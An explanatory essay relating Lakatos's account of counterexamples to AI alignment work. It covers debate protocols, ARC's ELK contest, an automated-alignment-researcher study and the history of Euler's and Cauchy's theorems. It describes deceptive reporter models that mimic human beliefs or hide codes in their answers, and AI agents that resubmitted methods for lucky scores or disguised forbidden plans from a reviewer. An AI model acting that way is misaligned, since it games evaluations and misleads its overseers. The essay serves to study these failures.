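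"Not much more complex" assumes that Alice offers only a few subclaims in each round, because the bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Alice could present 1,000 steps as ten rounds of halving, but this doesn't make the chain stable. Each half must be true for the whole to be true, so ρ is 2 in every round, and her guaranteed reward is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048.

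The theorem also doesn't show how to find this Bob. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run it. They hope training would find something similar.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-authored the July 2026 revision, found and fixed the mistake. The corrected definition limits the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong. The condition meant to repair the argument for debate therefore had to be corrected too, as the paper explains in a footnote.

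### Are important questions stable?

Nobody has shown that the questions people most want to ask AI systems have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect many arguments in empirical science and law to be stable because they rest on more evidence than they need. Mathematical proofs generally aren't stable, since one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof assistant and debate only the rest. This would work best if every important question divided neatly into these two parts, which they call an optimistic hope.

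They also argue that stability is a natural requirement when the judge is human. If a judge is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance that all are right is only 37%, so the judge would be right to doubt the conclusion even if nobody were lying.

That is a good reason to reject such arguments, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the answer. Many safety questions have the same form as the long chain. For example, the claim "This program contains no backdoor" is false if a single line in 100,000 lets an attacker in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could make the case for a program more stable by supplying many overlapping tests. This should help with a mistake that shows up in many of the tests, but not with a backdoor that opens only for one password.

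One critic thought that the paper's title was overstated, and that the paper shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. A reply was that obfuscation now threatens only debate's usefulness, not its safety, which many people hadn't expected. Both points seem right. Developers who must act on an answer may be tempted to ignore a protocol that keeps rejecting true answers, and the proof of safety doesn't cover what they do then.

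### How much better could a debate be?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the prover-estimator protocol with a simpler one for the same kind of problem. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob, who doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of her argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

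Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of 99 papers support her, when in fact most of the 99 do not. At least a quarter of the papers on her list must then be misdescribed, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one. If each paper's support depends on another 99 claims of the same kind, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 16. Running the debate 72 times would catch her 99% of the time, while the full argument has 9,801 claims at the bottom. But if she claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single error would change the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out, so he can object that her argument is too sensitive.

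The older protocol guaranteed honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's. In the new one, honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. They treat human judgement as a black box that one can ask questions but can't see inside. They count every question put to it, including those Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. By this count, any checker that is right at least 90% of the time must check at least 800 steps in a chain of 1,000 different steps, and at least 800 million in the billion-step version. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't escape this limit, since its Bob reads everything.

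Alpha could show only that his conditions excluded the solids he knew about, not that they were the right ones. The limit here also applies to protocols nobody has thought of yet, as long as they treat the judge as a black box. Li and colleagues see two possible ways round it. A protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Or it might use the judge's internal workings, as some of the strongest results in complexity theory do, but for a human judge this would need something like the source code of human judgement. They also discuss work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), who avoid a second debater. One of their results needs an argument that still holds when a small fraction of its answers are wrong, which is a special case of stability. Another needs the judge's answers to follow an algebraic pattern, and there is little reason to expect this of people.

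### What a safety case would still need

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched one based on debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the sketch as linking success in debate to honesty, given further assumptions about training and deployment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists a trusted reward signal and assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

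The theorems help mainly with the last of these. *Convergence* means that training reaches the kind of strategies the theorems describe. *Exploration* means that the system tries enough different behaviour during training for the rewards to affect it. Training can't penalize a lie that the system never tries. Because the prover-estimator guarantee allows some wrong answers, it is best suited to low-stakes settings.

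The experiments don't fill the gap yet. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports the encouraging result in its title, but its protocol differs from those in the theorems, so it is weak evidence about stability or obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the sketch has "a lot more holes to fill". One hole is that debaters might hide information in the subclaims they choose.

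*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that even honest debaters who keep to the task can disclose information that they shouldn't. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that a debate with an efficient honest opponent and black-box judgement can't keep Alice's evidence hidden from her opponent and the judge together.

Another hole concerns the first lemma, that the judge can settle a simple step. The theorems mostly treat the human's answer as the truth. A critic of debate has asked what property judges need that a coin toss lacks, apart from being unbiased, and there is no precise answer yet. Several judges can outvote one another's occasional random mistakes. But adding judges doesn't help if they all share a false belief, and a dishonest debater who knows about the belief can steer the debate towards it.

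## Which responses people have been observed to make

Lakatos picked episodes that illustrate his categories, and anyone who matches alignment proposals to those categories does the same. Such episodes show that people make each response, but not how often. Measuring that would require identifying and counting the responses in a full record of people working on a problem. The nearest attempts don't include such a count, but they do show some responses that Lakatos left out.

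### Mathematicians solving problems in public

Since 2009, groups of mathematicians have sometimes worked on problems together in blog comments, where anyone can read their mistakes as well as their proofs. Timothy Gowers led the first of these collaborations, which are called Polymath projects. The smaller Mini-Polymath projects use problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

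Alison Pease, who studies mathematical reasoning and how to automate it, has used these records to test Lakatos's theory. Pease, Lawrence and colleagues (2017), in *Lakatos-style collaborative mathematics through dialectical, structured and abstract argumentation*, treated the responses Lakatos described as moves in a *dialogue game*, which has rules about who may say what and when. They applied the game to the conversation in *Proofs and Refutations* and to hand-coded excerpts that they picked from the third Mini-Polymath project, held in 2011. Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, conclude from this work that Lakatos-style reasoning describes "at least some" real conversations. They don't report how often each response occurred, and a count from hand-picked excerpts would be weak evidence of how common each one is.

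The existing counts classify comments by content. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, examined all 174 comments on one Mini-Polymath problem. A third gave examples, and 24% developed the final proof. Pease and Martin (2018), in *Automating "human-like" example-use in mathematics*, report that 83% of the comments about examples concerned counterexamples or cases whose status was still undecided. These figures suggest that people spent slightly more of the conversation on possible counterexamples than on the final proof, but the counts don't show what anyone did after finding a counterexample.

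In 2011, participants in one exchange were working on a problem about a set of points, no three of them in a straight line. A line turns clockwise around one point until it meets another, then turns around that one, and so on for ever. They had to show that, for some choice of starting point and line, the line turns around every point infinitely often. One participant, Jerzy, suggested an equilateral triangle with a fourth point at its centre, and thought that the line would go round the corners and never return to the centre. Four minutes later, Joe replied that this wasn't true.

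Joe was right, because a line that starts at the centre turns around two corners, comes back to the centre and continues in the same way. Some other starting lines stay on the corners for ever, but the problem needs only one that works. So Jerzy's example was not a counterexample, and nobody had to redefine a term or restrict the claim. Lakatos has no name for this response, which is to check the supposed counterexample and find a mistake in it. Christiano did the same with his story about an AI that simulates every atom.

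Pease and Martin also studied the first Mini-Polymath project, from 2009, and drew their categories from the comments instead of starting with Lakatos's. In that problem, a grasshopper has to make *n* jumps of given lengths, in any order, without landing on any of *n* − 1 forbidden points. Pease did most of the coding and discussed it with Martin until they agreed. They covered 160 comments, about 80% of those leading up to the solution, and applied 98 different codes a total of 646 times. In a single sentence, one participant admits to having hoped that the shortest route would always have a certain form and gives jumps of 9, 10, 11 and 30 as a counterexample. This looks like surrender.

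Much of the observed behaviour does not fit Lakatos's list. People used simple examples to understand what a conjecture meant, and worst cases to plan a proof. They also thanked one another and introduced their own ideas very humbly, which Delta never does. Lakatos's list covers responses made once somebody has a claim to defend, and a lot of this conversation happened before that.

Surrender is also unlikely in discussions of an Olympiad problem. Everyone knows that the setters already have a proof, so nobody will give up the main claim or restrict it to a safe domain. Participants can refute only the conjectures they make along the way. Pease and colleagues describe a computer model that could distinguish comments on Mini-Polymath problems from comments on open research problems with 90% accuracy, so the two kinds of conversation differ noticeably. Alignment is an open problem, and its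 researchers don't know whether it has a solution.

### Software that responds to counterexamples

Pease has also programmed Lakatos's responses, which requires sharper definitions than Lakatos gave. In Martin and Pease's version, monster-barring revises the concept that the conjecture is about, such as "polyhedron", while monster-adjustment revises a concept used in defining it, such as "face". Some cases can still be hard to classify. When Delta redefined "edge" to exclude the cylinder, he revised a concept used in defining "polyhedron", as in monster-adjustment, but he did so to exclude a solid, as in monster-barring.

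Her program, HRL, builds on Simon Colton's earlier program, HR. HR starts with a database of examples, such as particular numbers, and forms new concepts from old ones by fixed rules. It then looks for patterns among the concepts and states them as conjectures. Other software tries to prove the conjectures or find counterexamples.

HRL runs several copies of HR as separate agents, each with different examples and a different measure of what is interesting. For instance, an agent whose only examples of primes were 3, 5 and 7 might conjecture that all primes are odd, and an agent with 2 among its examples could refute it. The agents send their conjectures, concepts and counterexamples to a central agent, which runs the discussion and uses Lakatos's methods to modify faulty conjectures. According to Pease and Martin, HRL includes all of Lakatos's main methods.

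A related system, the Theorem Modifier, takes a conjecture and tries to prove it. If it can't, it uses examples to look for a modified version that it can prove. Pease and Martin report what happened when someone gave it the false claim that all groups are Abelian. A group is a set with a way of combining any two elements, subject to a few rules, and it is Abelian if the order of combination never matters. The system couldn't prove the claim, but it found that all *self-inverse* groups are Abelian. These are groups in which every element combined with itself gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. The proof takes one line:

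*ab* = (*ab*)⁻¹ = *b*⁻¹*a*⁻¹ = *ba*

This is a strategic withdrawal, and better than Beta's in one respect, because the system has a proof for its smaller domain. The Teacher would still complain that the domain is too small. The integers under addition, for example, are Abelian but not self-inverse.

People had to supply HR with starting examples, rules for forming concepts and measures of interest. In the 2017 study, people also had to translate the mathematicians' comments into formal moves before the software could work out which claims currently stood.

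In a typical system of this sort, a claim stands if other arguments defeat every attack on it. If someone entered the dispute about Euler's formula into the system, the nested cubes would defeat the formula, Delta's definition would defeat the nested cubes, and the formula would stand again until someone attacked the definition. The software can track the dispute, but people still have to judge whether the definition was good.

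### A contest to make a model report what it knows

In alignment, the best record of many people responding to the same counterexample comes from a contest ARC ran in early 2022. ARC offered prizes for ways of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem Christiano and colleagues had described in their 2021 report.

Suppose an AI model, the *predictor*, has learned to predict what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. A second model, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer. They want it to become a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor's internal state indicates about the vault, but it might become a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

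The two reporters give the same answers as long as people are right about the training cases. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. As *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, the training doesn't favor either way of answering. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center said that it could describe such a case for every training strategy it had thought of.

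*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the first round drew 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals in total and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

A prize didn't mean that a proposal worked. It meant that the proposal dealt with all the counterexamples ARC had already listed, so that ARC had to assume something new and pessimistic about the world to defeat it. ARC then described a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals. It grouped about 90% of all the submissions in this way, by what defeated them. The main families were:

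| Strategy | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter uses the state like dice and describes a random world that fits the video |
| Penalise reporters that help to predict what people believe | A human simulator scrambled so that nobody can reuse it |
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Penalise abrupt changes of answer | A predictor whose internal state changes abruptly anyway |
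| Penalise reading too many parts of the predictor | Working out what people believe sometimes takes fewer parts |
| Compress the predictor's state first | The compression itself simulates a human |
| Use the reporter to change the predictor's state, and check that its later answers are plausible | The reporter treats the change as an instruction about what to pretend |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually better predictors | The predictor starts to use a completely new way of predicting |
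| Let the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | It invents a situation that makes the model do an unrelated calculation |

Most of these counterexamples are human simulators with some extra trick. The proposals were also similar. The winners list has 16 entries under usefulness to another AI, including one from Karnofsky and one from Krakovna and two colleagues. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the entries would converge.

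### How the entrants repaired their proposals

Neither ARC nor the entrants used Lakatos's terms, but three of the repairs are documented well enough to try classifying them.

Rewarding useful answers improves on rewarding variable ones, because random answers don't help anybody. The hidden lemma is that the reporter can help another AI only by telling the truth. This is false, because the reporter can use its answers as a code. Suppose it is asked 20 yes-or-no questions that people can't answer. If it answers however it likes, its answers can carry 20 bits of information, enough to pick out one of about a million messages. If the true answers are each 90% predictable, they carry only about 9 bits, so the dishonest reporter can be more useful.

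Entrants responded by limiting how freely the reporter could phrase its answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. This is close to lemma-incorporation, since the new requirements target the step that failed. ARC then pointed to facts that consistency doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. Developers could avoid questions obviously unrelated to the task, but that is piecemeal exclusion, and it leaves more natural cases. For example, the video doesn't settle whether somebody has tampered with the camera.

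Sam Marks proposed the strategy of penalising abrupt changes. A thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then try again in half a second, then in a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames. A direct translator would give nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a human simulator would report the diamond missing for the first nine and then abruptly report it present.

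This proposal relies on the lemma that similar situations produce similar internal states in the predictor. The lemma fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes what it describes. One repair is to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly. This is again lemma-incorporation, but somebody has to make the new condition true, and ARC had not found a version that worked. One difficulty is that even a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

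In the third repair, some entrants fixed in advance which parts of the predictor the reporter could read, because a reporter that chooses for itself can sometimes work out what people believe from fewer parts than it needs to find the truth. But a predictor might store the same kind of fact in a different place each time, and then an honest reporter wouldn't find it. ARC thought this forced developers to let the reporter choose again, which would bring back the original problem. Lakatos has no name for this kind of circular repair. The pupils in his dialogue mostly change the claim or the meaning of its terms, while the entrants also change the thing the claim is about.

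The three cases contain lemma-incorporation twice, piecemeal exclusion once and no monster-barring. They don't show that alignment researchers seldom bar monsters, because ARC paid only for proposals that dealt with its counterexamples. An entrant who denied that the human simulator was a real problem couldn't win, and anybody who surrendered had no reason to enter. ARC also set aside proposals to add or protect cameras, because it was mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. ARC was therefore also restricting the problem, but to the hard cases, whereas Beta retreats to easy ones.

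The descriptions also come from ARC, which was acting as the breaker and summarising many entries at once. ARC admits that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Three repairs picked from a summary of 197 proposals can show that a response occurs, but not how common it is.

### Automated researchers and measured failures

A much larger sample comes from AI agents rather than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to retrain small open models to mitigate ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking.

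Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and shared their results. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and another AI checked their code. In all, they produced 1,601 methods.

A method's score on one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

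closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each one. With shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent couldn't get a good overall score by treating an awkward benchmark as an exception. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single benchmark, the resulting fix didn't generalise.

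The agents usually stayed close to one kind of method. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they switched to a different kind of training once it did better. Their methods also grew more complicated during every run, much as Alpha complained the theorem would. Among methods from the same stage of a run, though, the more complicated ones didn't reliably score higher.

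Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, for instance by presenting an imitation of a benchmark as a general pattern. This is a little like monster-adjustment, except that Rho believes his own redescription. Lakatos has no category for resubmitting an unchanged method, because recounting a cube's edges gives the same answer.

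For comparison, 28 human researchers supplied 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and could work for up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

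Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their results and try again. This seems decisive for studying responses to counterexamples, since the people could offer a conjecture but never respond to its refutation, while the agents had dozens of rounds. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by luck, with normally distributed scores, the best would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than the average. The study suggests that the agents didn't need a human starting point, since 30 runs that began from a person's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

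The fixes worked beyond the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But each test measured only the failure the method was meant to fix, so these tests would not detect a method that made a model less sycophantic but more deceptive.

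Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failure can worsen another. To guard against this, they ran a further experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and they rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse. This rule checks for harm only among those ten failures. The best method reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

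The agents would have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much important alignment research is hard to supervise in this way. They worry that an automated researcher could produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, with an error that neither people nor other AI systems notice, so that nobody would have a counterexample to respond to.

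## Telling progress from evasion

Even a complete count of how people respond to counterexamples wouldn't show which responses were good. Lakatos had two sets of standards for judging them. He developed one for mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations* and wrote the other a few years later for the natural sciences. The second set defines several ways in which a change can be ad hoc.

### Turning the picture-frame into an example

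*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (Corfield, 2009) quotes the seven steps that the 1976 book lists for the method of proofs and refutations. The first four describe lemma-incorporation, from the original conjecture to the new condition. In the other three, mathematicians look for the new condition in the proofs of other theorems, recheck conclusions drawn from the refuted conjecture, and turn the counterexamples into examples of something new.

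Lemma-incorporation alone doesn't do this for the picture-frame. The Teacher's theorem covers only simple polyhedra, and the frame isn't one. This disappoints a pupil called Zeta. The class wanted a relation between V, E and F for any polyhedron, and came across the number 2 only because it started with familiar solids. So Zeta tries to build a picture-frame to see how the value of V − E + F changes.

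He starts with two ordinary solids, for which V − E + F adds up to 4, and pastes them together along one face. The two faces that meet disappear. The vertices and edges around them merge in pairs, which leaves V − E unchanged because a polygon has as many vertices as edges. The value for the new solid is therefore 4 − 2 = 2. If he pastes two solids together in two separate places, as one could make a frame from two U-shaped pieces, four faces disappear and the value is 4 − 4 = 0. This is the number that refuted Euler's formula. Each further solid pasted on in two places adds 2 and removes 4, so every new tunnel lowers the value by 2:

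V − E + F = 2 − 2*g*

Here *g* is the number of tunnels, and Euler's formula is the case in which *g* is 0. Rho gets the same result by cutting instead of pasting. Cutting through one bar turns the frame into an ordinary solid and adds two faces and as many edges as vertices. The solid has the value 2, so the frame must have had the value 0.

The new formula also makes predictions about solids that the class hasn't discussed. Put two of the mitred picture-frames side by side and join them along one outer face, so that they make a window with two openings. The result has 28 vertices, 60 edges and 30 faces:

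28 − 60 + 30 = −2

This is what the formula gives for two tunnels.

It also led to a better concept. Lhuilier had published a similar formula in 1812–13 that used the number of tunnels in a solid, but Johann Listing pointed out in 1861 that branching tunnels can't always be counted. A Y-shaped tunnel with three openings could count as one tunnel or three. Reinhold Hoppe later replaced this count with the number of cuts one can make while leaving the solid in one piece. For the Y-shaped tunnel that number is 2, which gives the right value in the formula. Lakatos calls this a *proof-generated* concept because it comes from what the proof does to the solid, not from how the solid looks.

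The pupils extend the formula further by adding 1 for each ring-shaped face, which gives 3 for the crested cube, and by summing the values for the separate surfaces of a solid with a cavity, which gives 4 for the nested cubes. Gamma calls these additions "degeneration". He would instead draw the missing lines across a ring-shaped face and treat the nested cubes as two surfaces. Lakatos seems to sympathise, since he tells the story of J. C. Becker, who worked for years on a formula of this sort and announced that it brought the subject to a conclusion. Becker then learned that Lhuilier had known it all more than fifty years earlier.

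A more general formula isn't necessarily deeper, but the dialogue offers no rule for telling when it is. Alpha says that depth is a matter of taste, and Gamma suggests that mathematics should have critics, as literature does. Currie sees a similar gap in Lakatos's account of stretching concepts. One could stretch "polyhedron" to include continuous functions, define their faces and edges, and calculate V − E + F for them, but this would be silly. His best suggestion is that worthwhile stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which he admits is hardly satisfactory.

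### What each condition costs

The pupil Omega warns that every condition makes a theorem safer but also makes it apply to fewer cases. If the Teacher had made the lemma about removing triangles a condition when Gamma first refuted it, his theorem would have applied only to the tetrahedron. The Teacher replaced the lemma instead, and Omega thinks this should be the general rule for counterexamples that refute a lemma but not the conjecture.

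Sometimes no change to a lemma is enough, and one needs a different proof. Lakatos compares three proofs of Euler's formula. Legendre's proof projects the solid from a point inside it onto a surrounding sphere, so there must be a point from which the projected faces don't overlap. Joseph Gergonne's proof imagines one face as transparent and requires the whole inside to be visible through it. Cauchy's proof only requires that the surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed. Each proof covers more solids than the one before, and Cauchy's covers solids with deep dents that the other two can't handle.

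Omega isn't satisfied with Cauchy's proof either. A second star-polyhedron also has 12 star-shaped faces, but they are arranged differently from the urchin's, and it has 30 edges and 20 vertices. Its value is 20 − 30 + 12 = 2. Cauchy's proof doesn't explain why, but a later, deeper proof by Henri Poincaré does. According to Currie, Poincaré's proof also explains the cylinder but not the solids with tunnels.

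Pi thinks Omega has overlooked the cases that lemma-incorporation adds to a theorem. Before Cauchy, nobody would have called a globe with a political map on it a polyhedron. But his proof works on the globe if no country or sea forms a ring, because the faces don't have to be flat. The theorem therefore excludes the picture-frame but now covers every such map. To judge how much a condition narrows a theorem, one has to look at everything the new proof covers as well as the cases it excludes.

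### Progressive and degenerating changes

Lakatos turned to the natural sciences in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) and a longer essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). A *research programme* is a series of theories that share some central claims. When a prediction fails, the programme's supporters keep these claims and change other assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach as a radical revision of Popper's test for distinguishing science from non-science. The approach is also close to the method in *Proofs and Refutations*. *Reconstructing Lakatos* (Motterlini, 2002) reports that Lakatos labelled a file of notes "Research Programmes as a Continuation of the Method of Proofs and Refutations".

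Lakatos allowed changes that protect a theory from a counterexample, but he distinguished two kinds. A change is *progressive* if the new theory makes unexpected predictions that the old one didn't, and observation confirms at least some of them. Otherwise the change is *degenerating*.

For example, astronomers found that Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where the planet should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier's proposal saved Newton's theory, but it also made a prediction that astronomers could check with a telescope.

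Lakatos distinguished three kinds of ad hoc change:

1. The change predicts nothing new. An astronomer might have said that some undetectable influence pushes Uranus by exactly the amount observed.
2. The change predicts something new, but none of it turns out to be right. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unknown planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist.
3. The change may predict new facts correctly, but it doesn't fit the programme's own way of solving problems. Ptolemy's astronomy was supposed to explain the heavens by steady circular motion. He got better predictions by making a planet's motion steady only as seen from a point away from the centre of its circle, which gave up much of the original idea.

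These definitions also apply fairly well to alignment. Reclassifying a misbehaving tool as an agent is ad hoc in the first way. A penalty that should prevent several kinds of damage is ad hoc in the second way if tests show that it prevents only the kind developers had already seen. A filter for dangerous requests, added to a scheme that was supposed to give a system good values, is ad hoc in the third way even if it works well. That matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the scheme is right, though someone who only wants to prevent harm may be happy with the filter.

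Motterlini matches the responses in *Proofs and Refutations* with Lakatos's later views. Surrender corresponds to naive falsificationism, the view that scientists should abandon a theory as soon as an observation contradicts it. Monster-barring removes content and turns Euler's conjecture into a convention. Only the responses that lead to new problems and solve some of them resemble progressive change.

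The later standards have a serious limitation, though. In *Proofs and Refutations* Lakatos gave rules for improving a conjecture, but he later said he could judge what scientists had done and wouldn't advise them on what to do next. He also set no time limit, so a programme that looks hopeless may recover, and people may recognise that an experiment was decisive only decades later. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that such standards forbid nothing. Lakatos did think journals should refuse papers from degenerating programmes and foundations should refuse to fund them, but this is hard to justify if nobody can say when a programme is finished.

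A research funder can live with some of this uncertainty, but a developer who has to decide this month whether to release a system can't wait for it to be resolved. A programme can also be progressive while its latest scheme is still unsafe, much as astronomers could make steady progress while their predictions were wrong. So a developer needs some further test before relying on a scheme.

### Cauchy, Abel and Seidel

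Lakatos's best case for lemma-incorporation comes from the theory of infinite sums. In 1821 Cauchy claimed to prove that if one adds up infinitely many continuous functions, and the sum converges at every point, then the sum is continuous too. Roughly, a function is continuous if its graph has no jumps. In 1826 Abel gave this counterexample:

sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

Every term is a smooth wave. The sum is φ/2 between −π and π, so it rises towards π/2, or about 1.57, as φ approaches π. But at π every term is 0, so the sum drops to 0.

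Cauchy splits the sum into its first *n* terms and a remainder. The first part is a finite sum of continuous functions, so it changes only slightly when φ does. The remainder is small if *n* is large enough. The whole sum should therefore change only slightly too.

The hidden lemma is that a single *n* makes the remainder tiny at all the nearby points. A simpler example, the powers *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on for *x* from 0 to 1, shows how this can fail. The powers shrink towards 0 if *x* is less than 1 but stay at 1 if *x* is 1, so the limit has a jump. Getting below 0.01 takes 44 steps when *x* is 0.9, 459 when it is 0.99 and 4,603 when it is 0.999, and no number of steps is enough for every *x* below 1.

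Convergence is *uniform* if one number is enough everywhere. Writing *r*ₙ(*x*) for the remainder after *n* terms, the condition is:

for every ε > 0 there is an *N* such that |*r*ₙ(*x*)| < ε for all *n* ≥ *N* and all *x*

With this condition, Cauchy's theorem is true. According to Currie's summary of Lakatos, Philipp Seidel found it in 1847 by examining Cauchy's proof.

Abel had responded differently. He restricted such theorems to power series, which have the form *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … and don't cause this problem in the interval where they converge. This is a strategic withdrawal, and it gives up more than it needs to. For example, it excludes:

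sin φ + ¼ sin 2φ + ⅑ sin 3φ + …

The remainder after *n* terms is less than 1/*n* for every φ, so the convergence is uniform and the sum is continuous. But its graph is vertical at φ = 0, so it can't be written as a power series around that point. Seidel's condition covers this sum, and it also covers Abel's power series a little inside the ends of their interval. Mathematicians also use the condition to prove other theorems, such as the one that lets them integrate an infinite sum term by term. So Seidel's response was better than Abel's by Lakatos's standards.

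Seidel's condition, uniform convergence, guarantees that a limit of continuous functions is continuous, but it still leaves out some sequences whose limits are continuous anyway. The functions *xⁿ* − *x*²ⁿ converge to 0 everywhere between 0 and 1, so their limit is continuous. Yet each function reaches ¼ somewhere in that interval, so the convergence isn't uniform. The Teacher's theorem similarly leaves out a drilled cube that happens to satisfy Euler's formula.

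### Objections to the history

Currie accepts much of Lakatos's account but doubts some of the history. Lakatos praised Cauchy as a rigorous exception-barrer, someone who looked for a safe domain in which his proofs were valid. Currie finds no evidence in the book that Cauchy treated the exceptions to this theorem this way, and notes that Lakatos elsewhere suggests Cauchy tried to ignore them.

Lakatos also dated the method of proofs and refutations to the 1840s and credited Seidel with its discovery. Currie asks how Archimedes, Euler and Gauss managed without it, and Corfield likewise finds this account odd. Lakatos had a partial answer in an older method, in which mathematicians drew consequences from a conjecture until they reached something known to be true, then tried to reverse the steps. He thought this method could prove or reject a conjecture but not improve it. But Lhuilier had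 already improved Euler's formula by 1813. Lakatos attributed that to guessing, which makes the date easier to defend but looks a little convenient.

The most damaging objection comes from Lakatos himself. In a later essay, which Currie describes in a note, he argued that Cauchy hadn't made a mistake. On this reading, Cauchy was working with a different theory of the number line, which goes back to Leibniz and allows points infinitely close to one another. Convergence "at every point" then has to include those points. In the example with powers, if *x* is 1/*n* below 1, the *n*th power stays near 0.37 however large *n* gets. So the theorem's condition fails at some points infinitely close to 1, and the example is no longer a counterexample. Seidel would then have translated Cauchy's theorem into a new theory instead of finding a lemma that Cauchy had missed.

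This resembles Pi's argument, in defence of Delta, that the critics had changed the meaning of the words. If it is right, the case is poor evidence that lemma-incorporation fairly beat its rivals. The mathematical comparison holds whatever Cauchy meant, because for ordinary real numbers Seidel's condition covers sums that Abel's restriction excludes.

The comparison also leaves out time, since Abel's restriction was available 21 years before Seidel's condition. A mathematician who needed a reliable theorem in 1830 would have done well to use power series. Lakatos seems right about which response teaches people more in the end, but a different response is sometimes the better choice in the meantime.

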